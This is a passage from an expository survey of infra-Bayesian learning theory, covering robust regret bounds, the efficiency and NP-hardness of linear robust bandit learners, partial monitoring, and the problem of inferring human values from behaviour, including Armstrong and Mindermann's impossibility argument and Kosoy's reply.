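A third approach, which Appel and Kosoy also discuss, keeps ordinary hypotheses and adds a term to the regret bound that grows with T and with the distance between the truth and the hypothesis class. This works well if some hypothesis is approximately right in every state, as most results of this kind require, but realistic models tend to be inaccurate in some states.

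### Matolcsi's hot stove

Matolcsi argues in his essay that low regret implies rather little about a learner's behaviour in environments that its hypotheses don't fully describe, even if those hypotheses are partial.

Suppose an agent receives a loss of 1 for touching a hot stove and a loss of 3 for each rainy day, and cannot influence the weather. Its policy is to touch the stove every day until the weather first fails to alternate between dry and rainy, and never again after that. If its hypotheses are ordinary ones that give each day the same independent chance of rain, the policy has very low regret under all of them, because the pattern soon breaks and the agent burns its hand only about twice on average. But if the weather does always alternate, the agent burns its hand every day forever.

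Partial hypotheses don't automatically prevent this. Suppose each law confines the chance of rain to an interval, within which it may vary from day to day. If the upper end is below 1, Murphy can't keep the alternation going for long. If the upper end is 1, Murphy can do more harm by making it rain every day, in which case the agent loses 3 a day. With alternating weather and daily burns, it loses only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The foolish policy therefore has low robust regret under every law in the class. When the weather does alternate, the only true law is the one that allows any weather at all, and the agent does better than this law guarantees. The gap that let a learner settle for 0.4 when 0.8 was available also lets this agent suffer avoidable burns.

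The remedy is to include a law that explains the good luck. If the class includes "every second day is dry", that law guarantees a loss of at most 1.5 a day, so a policy that loses 2.5 a day has high regret. The law doesn't have to be exact. Matolcsi considers a sequence that follows the square-free numbers, which no finite-state model can generate. In the weather example, this means it rains on day n unless n is divisible by 4, 9, 25 or another square above 1. Under a simple law, days divisible by 4 or 9 are dry and the rest are left open. This law allows rain on 67% of days, and it actually rains on 61%. The unexplained dry days reduce the agent's loss by about 0.18 a day, too little to offset a daily burn that adds 1.

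So the guarantee is strong only if the laws in the class account for most of what goes well in the agent's life. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can specify a class that does this and is still small enough for a realistic agent. Even a law such as "everything unrelated to the stove causes an average loss of at most c a day" needs a period over which to take the average. If the period is fixed, ever longer wet and dry spells will eventually violate the law. If it grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime, testing the law can use up a large part of that lifetime, and the class is no longer learnable.

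Kosoy replied in the comments that a natural algorithm with low regret would be optimistic, and would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied that it should. She suggested a stricter standard, under which the agent must converge on a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She then withdrew that version of the standard, because two partial hypotheses can both be true even though no policy is optimal for both.

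The later theorems answer part of the critique. When Matolcsi wrote, he could report that certain classes were learnable but, except for an unpublished result on bandits, not how fast. The theorems now give learning rates for linear bandits and for tabular problems with resets. Kosoy's optimistic algorithm for linear bandits pulls only arms that are optimal under some hypothesis in the class, as she said it would. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm can also try other actions that yield useful information. But the theorems all keep the same definition of regret, so the foolish policy can still have low regret. They also don't show how to find a class of laws that is both small and informative enough.

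### The bounds side by side

The rates below leave out logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the whole rate.

| Setting | Assumption | Growth of regret or mistakes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust bandit with K arms | A true partial hypothesis, with any credal sets | √(K·T) | Older adversarial algorithms, as Kosoy (2024) notes |
| Robust linear bandit, any number of arms | True linear equations for the mean outcome, and transversality | d²·√T; log T if the hypotheses are far enough apart | Kosoy (2024) |
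| The same | The same | d·√T | Appel and Kosoy |
| General robust bandit | A true partial hypothesis, dec(ε) proportional to ε^p with p at most 1, and prediction errors that grow only logarithmically | T^(1−p/2) | Appel and Kosoy |
| Tabular robust reinforcement learning | A true partial hypothesis, visible states and regular resets | H·√(S³·A·T) | Appel and Kosoy |
| Robust reinforcement learning with hidden states | A true partial hypothesis, finitely many states and no traps | Average regret tends to zero, with no known rate | Kosoy's theorem, as Matolcsi reports it |
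| Predicting a set of possible labels | A true set-valued hypothesis | Constant, √T or T, depending on the class | Kosoy (2025) |
| Giving one acceptable answer | No true hypothesis | Up to T if the learner never hears whether its answer was acceptable; otherwise at most √T | Pour and colleagues |

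## Can such learners be computed efficiently?

A regret bound depends on the number of rounds, but not on how long the learner takes to decide what to do in each one. The prediction error of Appel and Kosoy's betting market grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but the market has to update a separate bettor for every hypothesis in every round. If fifty yes-or-no features distinguish the hypotheses, there are 2^50 of them. The logarithm of this number is about 35, but updating that many bettors at a billion per second takes thirteen days in each round. The password game has the opposite problem, because typing a digit takes no calculation but finding a fifty-digit password takes more than 500 trillion attempts on average.

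A usable learner has to keep both quantities low. The usual theoretical standard is polynomial time, meaning that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed the computational complexity of Kosoy's linear robust bandits as an open question, and Kosoy and Pathak answered part of it in October 2026.

Here, a learner is called efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and its regret is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0. Requiring only that average regret tend to zero would be too weak, because a learner facing a calculation of 2^50 steps could then pull arbitrary arms for 2^50 rounds while doing one step of the calculation per round. It would be fast in every round and would still learn in the end, but only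 after more rounds than anyone could wait for.

### A learner that enlarges an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak solve the case where each arm x is a point in a ball, each outcome y is a point in another ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations Cy + Bx + d = 0 that the mean outcome must satisfy. The equations must meet the transversality condition from the previous section.

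For example, let the arms be the numbers from −1 to 1, let the outcomes be the points (u, v) of the unit disc, and let the reward be u. Under the true hypothesis, the mean of v is 0.3 + 0.3x, and Murphy controls u. At x = −1, the mean of v is 0, so Murphy can push the reward down to −1. At x = 1, the mean of v is 0.6, so Murphy can push the reward down only to −0.8 before reaching the edge of the disc. The best arm is therefore x = 1, and V* is −0.8.

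The learner combines the arm and the outcome into a vector, w = (1, x, y). The equations confine the mean of this vector to an unknown linear subspace. The learner approximates the subspace with an ellipsoid centred on zero, which starts as a tiny ball and grows. It treats an outcome as plausible for an arm if the combined vector lies inside the ellipsoid. The standard algorithm for ordinary linear bandits, which Kosoy describes in her thesis, also uses an ellipsoid, but that one contains the parameter values that are still possible, and it shrinks as data come in.

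The simpler version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

1. If some arm has no plausible outcome, the learner chooses it. Otherwise it chooses the arm whose worst plausible outcome gives the highest reward.
2. It plays this arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average is not plausible, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

Suppose the learner in the example begins with x = −1, and Murphy returns (0.5, 0) every time. The learner then tries x = 1, where Murphy returns (0.4, 0.6). The ellipsoid is now a thin sheet that gives each arm in between a plausible outcome close to the line joining these two outcomes. Since x = −1 appears to guarantee 0.5, the learner goes back to it. This estimate is far too optimistic, but that does no harm as long as the learner keeps getting 0.5, so the learner never has to find out about outcomes that Murphy could choose but doesn't.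 If Murphy switches to (−1, 0), the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches it again, and x = 1 becomes the most promising arm.

The regret depends on how often a block's average outcome is implausible to the learner. When the average is plausible, the learner has earned at least the guarantee it expected. Averages of n noisy outcomes are off by roughly 1/√n, so the ellipsoid stays within about that distance of the true subspace, and the expected guarantee is at least V* minus about 1/√n. Such a block therefore adds at most about n · 1/√n = √n to the regret.

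In a block with an implausible average, the learner can lose an amount proportional to n. In the example, it loses 0.2 per round in the block where Murphy switches to −1. But there can't be many such blocks, because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least √2, and the vectors that stretch it have limited length. If the learner in the example plays a billion rounds in 1,000 blocks of a million, at most 175 blocks can have implausible averages.

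The two sources of regret add up to about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Longer blocks make the averages less noisy but increase the regret from each surprise. The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which gives regret on the order of T^(2/3).

### From T^(2/3) to √T

The fixed blocks waste rounds. In the example, the learner keeps playing x = −1 for a million rounds and loses 200,000, although the first outcome already contradicts what it expected. The improved algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

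It needs a measure of how implausible an outcome is. If V is the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, let p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, which is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid and grows with the square of the distance from its centre. The learner now considers every outcome in the ball, but adds a penalty for implausibility, and chooses the arm with the highest score:

score(x) = min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y) ].

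After each round, the learner computes the average outcome ȳ of the n rounds played so far in the block. It ends the block once n·p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, then updates V, giving longer blocks more weight. If p stays at 0.01, the block lasts 100 rounds. In the example, an outcome of (−1, 0) at the start of a block gives p a value above 1.8, however often the learner has seen the earlier outcomes. The block therefore ends after one round, and the learner loses 0.2 instead of 200,000.

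The proof that this gives √T is short. With high probability, the reward of any outcome y falls short of the arm's true guarantee by at most c·√p, where c grows only with the logarithm of T and with fixed features of the problem. The penalty λ·p covers all of this shortfall except for at most c²/(4λ), since that is the largest value of c·√p − λ·p. So the best score is at least V* − c²/(4λ), and a block of n rounds costs at most

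λ·n·p(x, ȳ) + n·c²/(4λ).

The stopping rule keeps n·p(x, ȳ) below 4, and the number of blocks is again logarithmic in T. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is λ + T/λ, which becomes √T when λ = √T. As with Kosoy's bounds, no learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The constants are large, however. The bound grows with 1/σ², where σ is the transversality constant, while the bound for Appel and Kosoy's inefficient algorithm grows with 1/σ. In the disc example, the learner can never lose more than 0.2 per round, because V* is −0.8 and no reward is below −1. With the example's numbers, Kosoy and Pathak's explicit bound drops below 0.2 per round only after more than ten trillion rounds. The algorithm may well do much better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak have not reported running it.

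Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with some help from language models in finding literature. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. Language models also drafted the appendix proofs over many rounds of feedback. The paper is very new, so few outsiders can have checked these proofs yet.

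### How the learner chooses an arm

Updating V and testing when to stop are simple matrix calculations. Choosing an arm is hard because each arm's score is the result of a minimization, and the learner must maximize this score over infinitely many arms.

Duality turns the two steps into one. The penalty λ·p is equal to the largest value of z·w − zᵀVz/(4λ) over all vectors z. The score is therefore a minimum over outcomes y of a maximum over z. A minimax theorem allows the learner to swap the order, because the expression is linear in y and concave in z. Once z is fixed, the worst outcome is easy to find. If the reward is a·x + b·y, and z_D is the part of z that multiplies y, the worst point of a unit ball lies directly opposite the vector b + z_D and contributes −|b + z_D|. This removes the minimization and leaves

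max over x and z of [ a·x + z₀ + z_X·x − |b + z_D| − zᵀVz/(4λ) ],

where z₀ and z_X are the parts of z that multiply the 1 and the arm in w.

The product z_X·x can still give this maximization several separate peaks, so a method that only climbs uphill may stop at the wrong one. But if one extra variable replaces the length |b + z_D|, the problem has a quadratic objective and only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. In 2016 Daniel Bienstock proved that a computer can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and one of them defines a bounded ellipsoid. An error of 1/T in each choice adds at most 1 to the total regret.

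The learner has to solve this problem only once per block. In the example, that is at most 118 times in a billion rounds.

### Small changes that make the problem intractable

The solution depends heavily on the shapes involved. A single quadratic inequality describes a ball in any number of dimensions, but shapes with flat faces and corners generally need more inequalities as the dimension grows, so Bienstock's theorem no longer applies. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

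| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Linear | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Planning here means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is already known. An efficient learner could also be used to plan efficiently. To plan for a hypothesis, we could run the learner in a simulation where Murphy always picks an outcome close to the worst that the hypothesis allows. After enough rounds the average regret is small, so an arm drawn at random from those the learner played is probably close to the best. Learning is therefore NP-hard whenever planning is, as long as the simulation can find these outcomes quickly.

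Two of the proofs use the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. When the outcomes form a simplex, their coordinates are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the hard example, each outcome has two coordinates for every point of the network, and the hypothesis fixes the difference t between them as a linear function of the arm. The reward is the sum of the numbers in all the pairs. Murphy minimizes it by setting one number in each pair to zero, which makes the other |t|, so the guaranteed reward is the sum of these absolute values. To maximize it, the planner must choose the sign of each difference, and each choice of signs divides the points into two groups.

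This case matters because a simplex is the natural set of outcomes when a hypothesis constrains the probabilities of finitely many events. Kosoy's regret bounds covered such hypotheses. The hardness result means that no efficient algorithm can handle every problem of this kind unless, contrary to common belief, NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. It does not rule out efficient algorithms for some of these problems.

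When the arms form a cube, each coordinate of an arm represents one point of the network. The guaranteed reward rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links, which is largest at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. Each corner divides the points into two groups, those with −1 and those with 1. A 50-dimensional cube has only 100 faces but 2^50 corners.

If the arms form a simplex instead, a problem in 50 dimensions has only 51 corners, and some corner is always at least as good as every other arm. The learner can then treat the corners as 51 arms and use Exp3, an older adversarial algorithm that achieves low robust regret when there are few arms. Exp3 keeps one weight for each arm, picks arms at random according to their weights, and increases an arm's weight when that arm gives a high reward. It doesn't use the hypotheses, so their complexity doesn't affect the computation.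 Each round is also trivial to compute because there are only 51 weights.

The third change is to allow trilinear equations. In the solvable case, the coefficients C that multiply the outcome are the same for every arm. If they may vary with the arm, even linearly, planning becomes NP-hard. Kosoy's original theorem allowed such equations, so the efficient algorithm covers only part of the class for which she proved a regret bound. In the hard example, the equations allow only one mean outcome for each arm, so Murphy can't affect the expected reward. The reward is in effect a cubic function of the arm, and finding its maximum would give the size of the largest clique in a network (the largest group of points that are all linked to one another). A learner that used ordinary probability distributions would face the same difficulty.

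### Easy planning, hard learning

Kosoy and Pathak show that learning can be hard even when planning is easy, using an example that we can describe as choosing a team. In each round, a manager picks k people out of n, then sees a chart of which pairs work well together. The reward is the share of pairs within the chosen team that work well together. Under each hypothesis, every pair in one particular team of k people works well together, and the other pairs are unrestricted. A manager who knows the true hypothesis can pick that team, which guarantees a reward of 1.

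Suppose Murphy shows the same chart in every round, and it contains at least one team of k people who all work well together. A hypothesis that names such a team is true, so V* is 1, and a learner with low regret has to find such a team. Finding one is the clique problem again, which is NP-hard. A hundred people can form about 17 trillion different teams of ten.

After one round, the learner in this example has all the data it will ever get. A learner with unlimited computing power would find a suitable team immediately and have almost no regret, so a bound that counts only rounds would not reflect the difficulty. The example uses finite sets of arms and a reward that multiplies arms by outcomes, so it lies outside the setting with balls and doesn't contradict the positive result. But it shows that a fast planner for each hypothesis is not enough for efficient learning. Kosoy and Pathak leave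 open which additional subroutines would be enough.

### Problems with states

The efficient algorithm applies only to bandits. When actions also change the learner's situation, the best known regret bound is Appel and Kosoy's, which assumes finitely many states and regular resets, but their algorithm is not efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret on the order of √T times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

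Exp3 doesn't help here because each arm is a policy for a whole episode. With ten states, four actions and five steps, there are 4^50, or about 10^30, deterministic policies. Planning is much easier. If the planner can quickly find the worst distribution for a single state and action, it can work backwards from the last step and pick the action with the best worst case in each state. But the example of the teams shows that easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning.

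Appel and Kosoy mention an existing polynomial-time algorithm that achieves regret on the order of √T in zero-sum games, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves, and Murphy's are hidden. For example, a robot that sees that a person has left the kitchen can't see what else the person might have done or how likely each possibility was.

Even an algorithm whose running time was polynomial in the number of states could be too slow for realistic problems. A room with twenty objects, each in one of ten positions, has 10^20 states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore calls for a language that describes large environments through their structure and still allows fast planning. One candidate builds large models out of smaller ones, either by combining parts that don't interact or by nesting short-term processes inside long-term ones. A computer can find the best policy for such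 a model in time polynomial in the length of its description. In 2023 the agenda listed regret bounds for this language and an infra-Bayesian version of it as future work.

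## Do the bounds still hold when the unknown is what a person values?

The regret bounds for robust bandits, and the algorithms that achieve them, assume that the learner can calculate its own reward. Appel and Kosoy give it a known reward function of actions and observations, and Kosoy and Pathak give it one of arms and outcomes. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a robot that cooks and cleans among people whose behaviour it can describe only with a set of distributions. The partial hypothesis covers how these people act but not what they want, because the robot already knows how to score its own work.

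A value learner's reward is hidden, meaning it is not a known function of what the learner observes. The learner sees what people choose and say, but not how well off they are as a result. Kosoy's optimistic algorithm for linear bandits follows the hypothesis that guarantees the most reward, and discards it if the rewards fall short. The proof fails at this discarding step when rewards are hidden, because the learner can't detect the shortfall and may follow a false hypothesis forever. Exp3's proof has a similar problem, since the algorithm has to observe a high reward before it can increase an arm's weight.

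The learner could instead use the expected value of the hidden reward given its observations, which it can calculate. Kosoy (2019) showed in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* that this substitution leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged but can conceal regret. In her example, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. The learner assigns equal probability to each being the good one, and its observations provide no evidence about which it is. Its expected reward is 1/2 whatever it does, so its regret appears to be zero, even though someone who knew the good action would earn 1 every time.

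### What a learner can achieve without seeing its reward

Partial monitoring is learning theorists' name for bandit-like problems with hidden rewards. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. For each action-outcome pair, one table gives the reward and another gives a signal. The learner knows both tables but observes only the signal.

According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the finite version of the problem in 2001. They proved that either regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, or some algorithm keeps it to the order of T^(3/4). Later researchers lowered the T^(3/4) bound to T^(2/3) and found that regret can grow at only four possible rates. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for adversarial outcomes.

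For example, suppose a learner serves tea or coffee every morning and earns 1 if it serves the drink the person would enjoy more that day. The benchmark is to serve the same drink every day, whichever is right more often.

| Class | Version of the example | Lowest achievable regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The person always enjoys tea more, and the learner knows it | 0 |
| Easy | The learner sees whether it served the right drink | √T |
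| Hard | The learner sees nothing after serving a drink, but can give up a morning's reward to ask which drink the person wants that day | T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | The learner sees nothing and can't ask | T |

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the difference between easy and hard games by how much reward the learner gives up to get information. In the hard version, the learner can lose up to K rewards by asking K questions. Its estimate of how often tea is right will still be off by about 1/√K, which can lose it up to about T/√K rewards over T mornings. The total loss is smallest when K is on the order of T^(2/3), or about 10,000 questions in a million mornings.

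The formal test applies to pairs of actions, such as serving tea and serving coffee, that tie for best when the outcomes occur with certain frequencies. In an easy game, the learner can estimate the difference between the two actions' average rewards using only the signals from those actions and any others that tie with them at those frequencies. In a hard game, it also needs signals from worse actions. In a hopeless game, there is some pair for which even the signals from all the actions are not enough.

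These results don't apply directly to partial hypotheses because, as Kosoy and Pathak point out, partial monitoring and robust regret use different benchmarks. Partial monitoring compares the learner with either the best action in the real environment or the single action that would have earned the most over all the rounds. The negative results still carry over, because the two benchmarks agree for an ordinary hypothesis, which leaves Murphy no choice. If a learner can't tell the ordinary hypotheses in a class apart well enough to act, adding partial hypotheses to the class won't help.

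In the classical theory, *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four classes to linear problems with finitely many actions, but leaves the classification open for a continuum of actions, which linear robust bandits usually have.

### When a majority vote is enough

A hidden reward doesn't always prevent learning. Suppose one of two options, A or B, is better for a person, and it is the same one every day. Each day the learner gives the person A or B, then sees which one the person picks when choosing alone. The learner earns 1 for giving the better option and 0 for the other, but never sees this reward.

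It has two partial hypotheses. If A is better, the person picks A with at least 60% probability each day. If B is better, that probability is at most 40%. Within these limits, the probability may change from day to day for any reason, including what the learner did earlier. The hypotheses limit how often the person chooses badly but don't explain how the person chooses.

The learner can decide by majority vote. If A is better, the vote is most likely to go wrong when the person picks A exactly 60% of the time, because any higher rate only adds votes for A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then limits the probability of a wrong or tied vote after n choices to

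exp(−2·n·0.1²) = exp(−0.02·n).

This is just under 1% for n = 231. The same holds for B by symmetry. If the learner takes a new vote every day, these probabilities add up to less than 51 however long it runs, so on average it hands over the wrong option fewer than 51 times.

This learner has bounded robust regret without seeing a reward or knowing how the person makes decisions. The result depends on the margin by which the person is certain to do better than chance, which is 0.1 in the formula. If the margin were 0.01, with hypotheses of "at least 51%" and "at most 49%", the formula would require 23,026 choices for an error of 1%. With a margin of 0.001, it would require 2.3 million.

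### Where the guarantee ends

To allow for people who often choose badly, a cautious designer might widen the sets to "at least 40%" if A is better and "at most 60%" if B is better. A person who picks A half the time now fits both hypotheses. With such a person, the learner sees the same distribution of evidence under either hypothesis, so its probability q of handing over A on a given day is also the same. Its expected regret that day is 1 − q if A is better and q if B is better. These add up to 1, so over T days the two totals add up to T, and the average daily regret under at least one of the hypotheses is at least 1/2. No learner can guarantee better than tossing a coin every day, which makes this a "hopeless" problem in the terminology of partial monitoring.

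Widening a credal set does less damage when the reward is visible. If a hypothesis lets an arm's mean reward fall to 0.2 instead of 0.4, the hypothesis guarantees less, so the benchmark falls too. The learner might earn less, but its regret doesn't have to rise. In the example with A and B, the wider sets allow more kinds of behaviour without changing what each option is worth. A person who knew the true hypothesis could still earn 1 every day, so the benchmark stays at 1 while the evidence that the learner needs disappears. (The designer could merge the two hypotheses into one that leaves open which option is better. The benchmark would then fall to 1/2, and a learner could have zero regret by tossing coins and learning nothing.)

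Piatti and colleagues found that a learner can fail to learn from noisy signals because its set of priors is too wide. Here the set of permitted behaviours is too wide, so the learner fails with any prior.

Keeping the narrow sets has its own risk. Suppose a person is better off with A but has a bias against it, and picks it 45% of the time. Both of the original hypotheses are now false. The probability that most choices favour B is about 94% after 231 choices and about 99.9% after 1,000. By then the learner's formula puts the chance of error at less than one in 400 million. More data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer, as in the earlier example where a person picks A 60% of the time but the hypotheses allow only 90% or 40%.

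The learner could discover that something is wrong if it checked its hypotheses as well as voting, because 450 choices of A in 1,000 are very unlikely when the rate is at most 40%, and even less likely when it is at least 60%. But rejecting both hypotheses wouldn't tell it which option is better. If the bias were a little stronger and the person picked A 35% of the time, the learner wouldn't detect a problem, because the behaviour would fit "B is better".

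The partial hypotheses weaken the assumption about people but don't remove it. An ordinary Bayesian value learner needs the right probability for every choice, while the learner with the narrow sets only needs it to be true that people choose what is better for them at least 60% of the time.

A designer can weaken this assumption further by using evidence from different settings. Suppose the learner sees the person choose at a shop, at home and after a long discussion. The hypotheses might require the person to choose the better option at least 60% of the time in at least two of these settings, without specifying which, and leave the third completely open. The learner finds the majority choice among 231 choices in each setting, then picks the option that wins in at least two settings. Its probability of error is at most 2%, even if the person is badly biased in one setting and nobody knows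 which. But the designer must still be right about the other two.

### Behaviour that fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of data would let a learner do without such assumptions. They suppose that the learner knows a person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. They then split the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner must find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

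Every reward function passes this test, because for any R the learner can choose a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. So even complete knowledge of behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, on rewards that the learner can't observe reliably, to show that whatever the learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. The learner with the wide sets was in this position, since its average regret was at least 1/2 and the largest possible was 1.

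Credal sets over behaviour don't help here, because the remaining uncertainty is about how behaviour relates to values, not about behaviour itself. Watching the same person in new situations doesn't help either. If people always acted optimally, a learner could narrow down their reward function by observing them in many environments. But when the planner is unknown, different reward functions can still fit the new observations if they are paired with different planners.

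The usual remedy when many explanations fit is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then construct three pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- The planner always outputs π, and every action has a reward of 0. This person wants nothing.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
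- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. This person always does what they like least.

No pair that fits can be much simpler than π, because applying p to R gives π. Each of these three pairs takes only a few more instructions to describe than π does, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

Another, more worrying pair consists of the intended reward function with its sign reversed and a planner that reverses the sign back before planning. This pair produces the same behaviour and its program is only slightly different in length, but its values are the exact opposite. A preference for simple explanations therefore can't reliably separate what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

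Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is much more complicated than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include details like these. The argument is plausible, but they present it as an informal conjecture.

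The conjecture is open to challenge. If behaviour comes from something like a planner acting on values, the shortest program for π might work the same way. A search for short programs would then find the intended pair first, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer because they have to include the intended pair. This might be enough for Occam's razor to favour the intended pair, since the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, and ten extra bits make a pair about a thousand times less likely. But differences this small depend on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair would be shorter.

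So Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and can't get these from observation. The rule that people pick the better option at least 60% of the time is one such assumption. They are fairly hopeful that a few would be enough. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people already share some of these assumptions.

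### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy responds to this argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She accepts that every policy is optimal for some reward function, namely the one that rewards following that policy, but denies that this makes values impossible to infer. She proposes looking for goals that the policy serves well and that are simple to describe.

To score a possible goal, she takes roughly the length of the shortest program that would serve the goal at least as well as the policy does, then subtracts the length of a description of the goal and the agent's initial beliefs. The highest score measures how far the policy should count as an agent, and the goals at or near this score are the candidates for what the agent wants.

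Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. If a goal takes 100 bits to describe, and the shortest program that serves it as well as the policy does takes 800 bits, the goal scores 800 − 100 = 700. The goal of following exactly this policy scores roughly 0, because it takes about 1,000 bits to describe and a program of about 1,000 bits to serve. A reward of 0 for everything scores no better, because even the shortest program serves it perfectly. The reverse of the first goal also scores badly, because the policy serves it so poorly that some very short program would do at least as well.

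This excludes all the problematic pairs, but it doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, whereas Kosoy considers only goals that the behaviour serves well. This restriction is itself a normative assumption, although much more general than a list of human biases. It would be wrong about someone who consistently works against their own interests in a way that happens to serve some other simple goal.

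The disagreement therefore depends partly on how irrational people are. Kosoy suspects that much of the experimental evidence of irrationality would not replicate. She also argues that people change their behavior after learning about a bias, unless the bias is too minor to be worth the effort. To her, this suggests that biases reflect noise or limited computing power rather than what people want.

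But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If people's views about what is rational depend on which arguments they have heard, asking them to identify their own mistakes may not give a stable answer.

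The mathematics of the reply is also incomplete. Kosoy expects the method to identify goals accurately only for policies with very high scores, so a perfect agent is the obvious test case. She used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of ideal agency, and conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI's policy for two different computable utility functions, then around any possible history the two functions differ only by scale and an added constant. According to a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. The agenda thus offers a promising definition, but no proof that behaviour determines values, even for an ideal agent.

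### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

Kosoy's earlier essay on imperceptible rewards restricts the reward function instead of the person. It starts from the learner that cannot tell from its observations which of two actions is good, because two states of the world have different rewards even though no experiment could distinguish them. Kosoy rules this out by defining states by their observable consequences. An instrumental state specifies what the learner would observe, and with what probability, after any sequence of actions. Two situations that match in all these respects are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

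An instrumental reward function assigns a number to every instrumental state. The function must be continuous. It must also assign a mixture of two states the weighted average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states. Kosoy proved that for every such function, the learner can perform an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward when the experiment began.

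One of her examples is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know at first which metal is heavier, so it can't tell whether it has sorted them correctly until it weighs one. Experiments can also cause damage. In another example, a machine uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening the window to check the result makes the machinery ruin it, so the machine has to do most of its work with the window closed.

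The regret bound covers a learner that sees which state it is in, like the robot, but doesn't know what its actions lead to or what each state is worth. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling that runs an experiment to estimate the reward before each new draw. If the learner cares about roughly the next N steps, its average regret per step is at most on the order of

((τ + t)·D·ln N / N)^(1/3)

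for large N. Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, τ limits how much a bad starting state can cost, and D measures how varied the possible reward functions are. Total regret therefore grows as N^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is also the rate for hard games in partial monitoring. For N equal to a million, the factor (ln N / N)^(1/3) is about 0.024, whereas a rate of √N would give 0.001.

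The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the learner can recover from any mistake, and that the expected duration of the experiments has a limit. It also assumes realizability, because the bound is an average over the prior, from which the true environment is supposed to come. Kosoy published the theorem in 2019, a year before the first posts on infra-Bayesianism.

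For a value learner, the choice of experiment is an even larger assumption. Kosoy mentions machines that estimate their reward by asking people questions, which is impractical to do all the time. The theorem defines the reward by the result of the experiment. If the experiment is to ask someone whether A or B is better, their average answer is the reward, and any bias in it becomes part of what the learner pursues. If the experiment is to watch what they pick, a person who is better off with A but picks it 45% of the time counts as valuing B slightly more. The theorem shows how to learn a hidden quantity that some known experiment measures correctly, but it can't establish that an experiment measures what a person values.

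### Hidden rewards and partial hypotheses

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines a way to combine hidden rewards with infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The designer first describes the world in the terms that matter for the goal, such as how many people have malaria, and uses credal sets to leave the rest unspecified. This description is called an ontology. Each of the learner's hypotheses adds details and includes a translation from its states to the designer's. The reward depends on the designer's states, which the learner doesn't have to observe.

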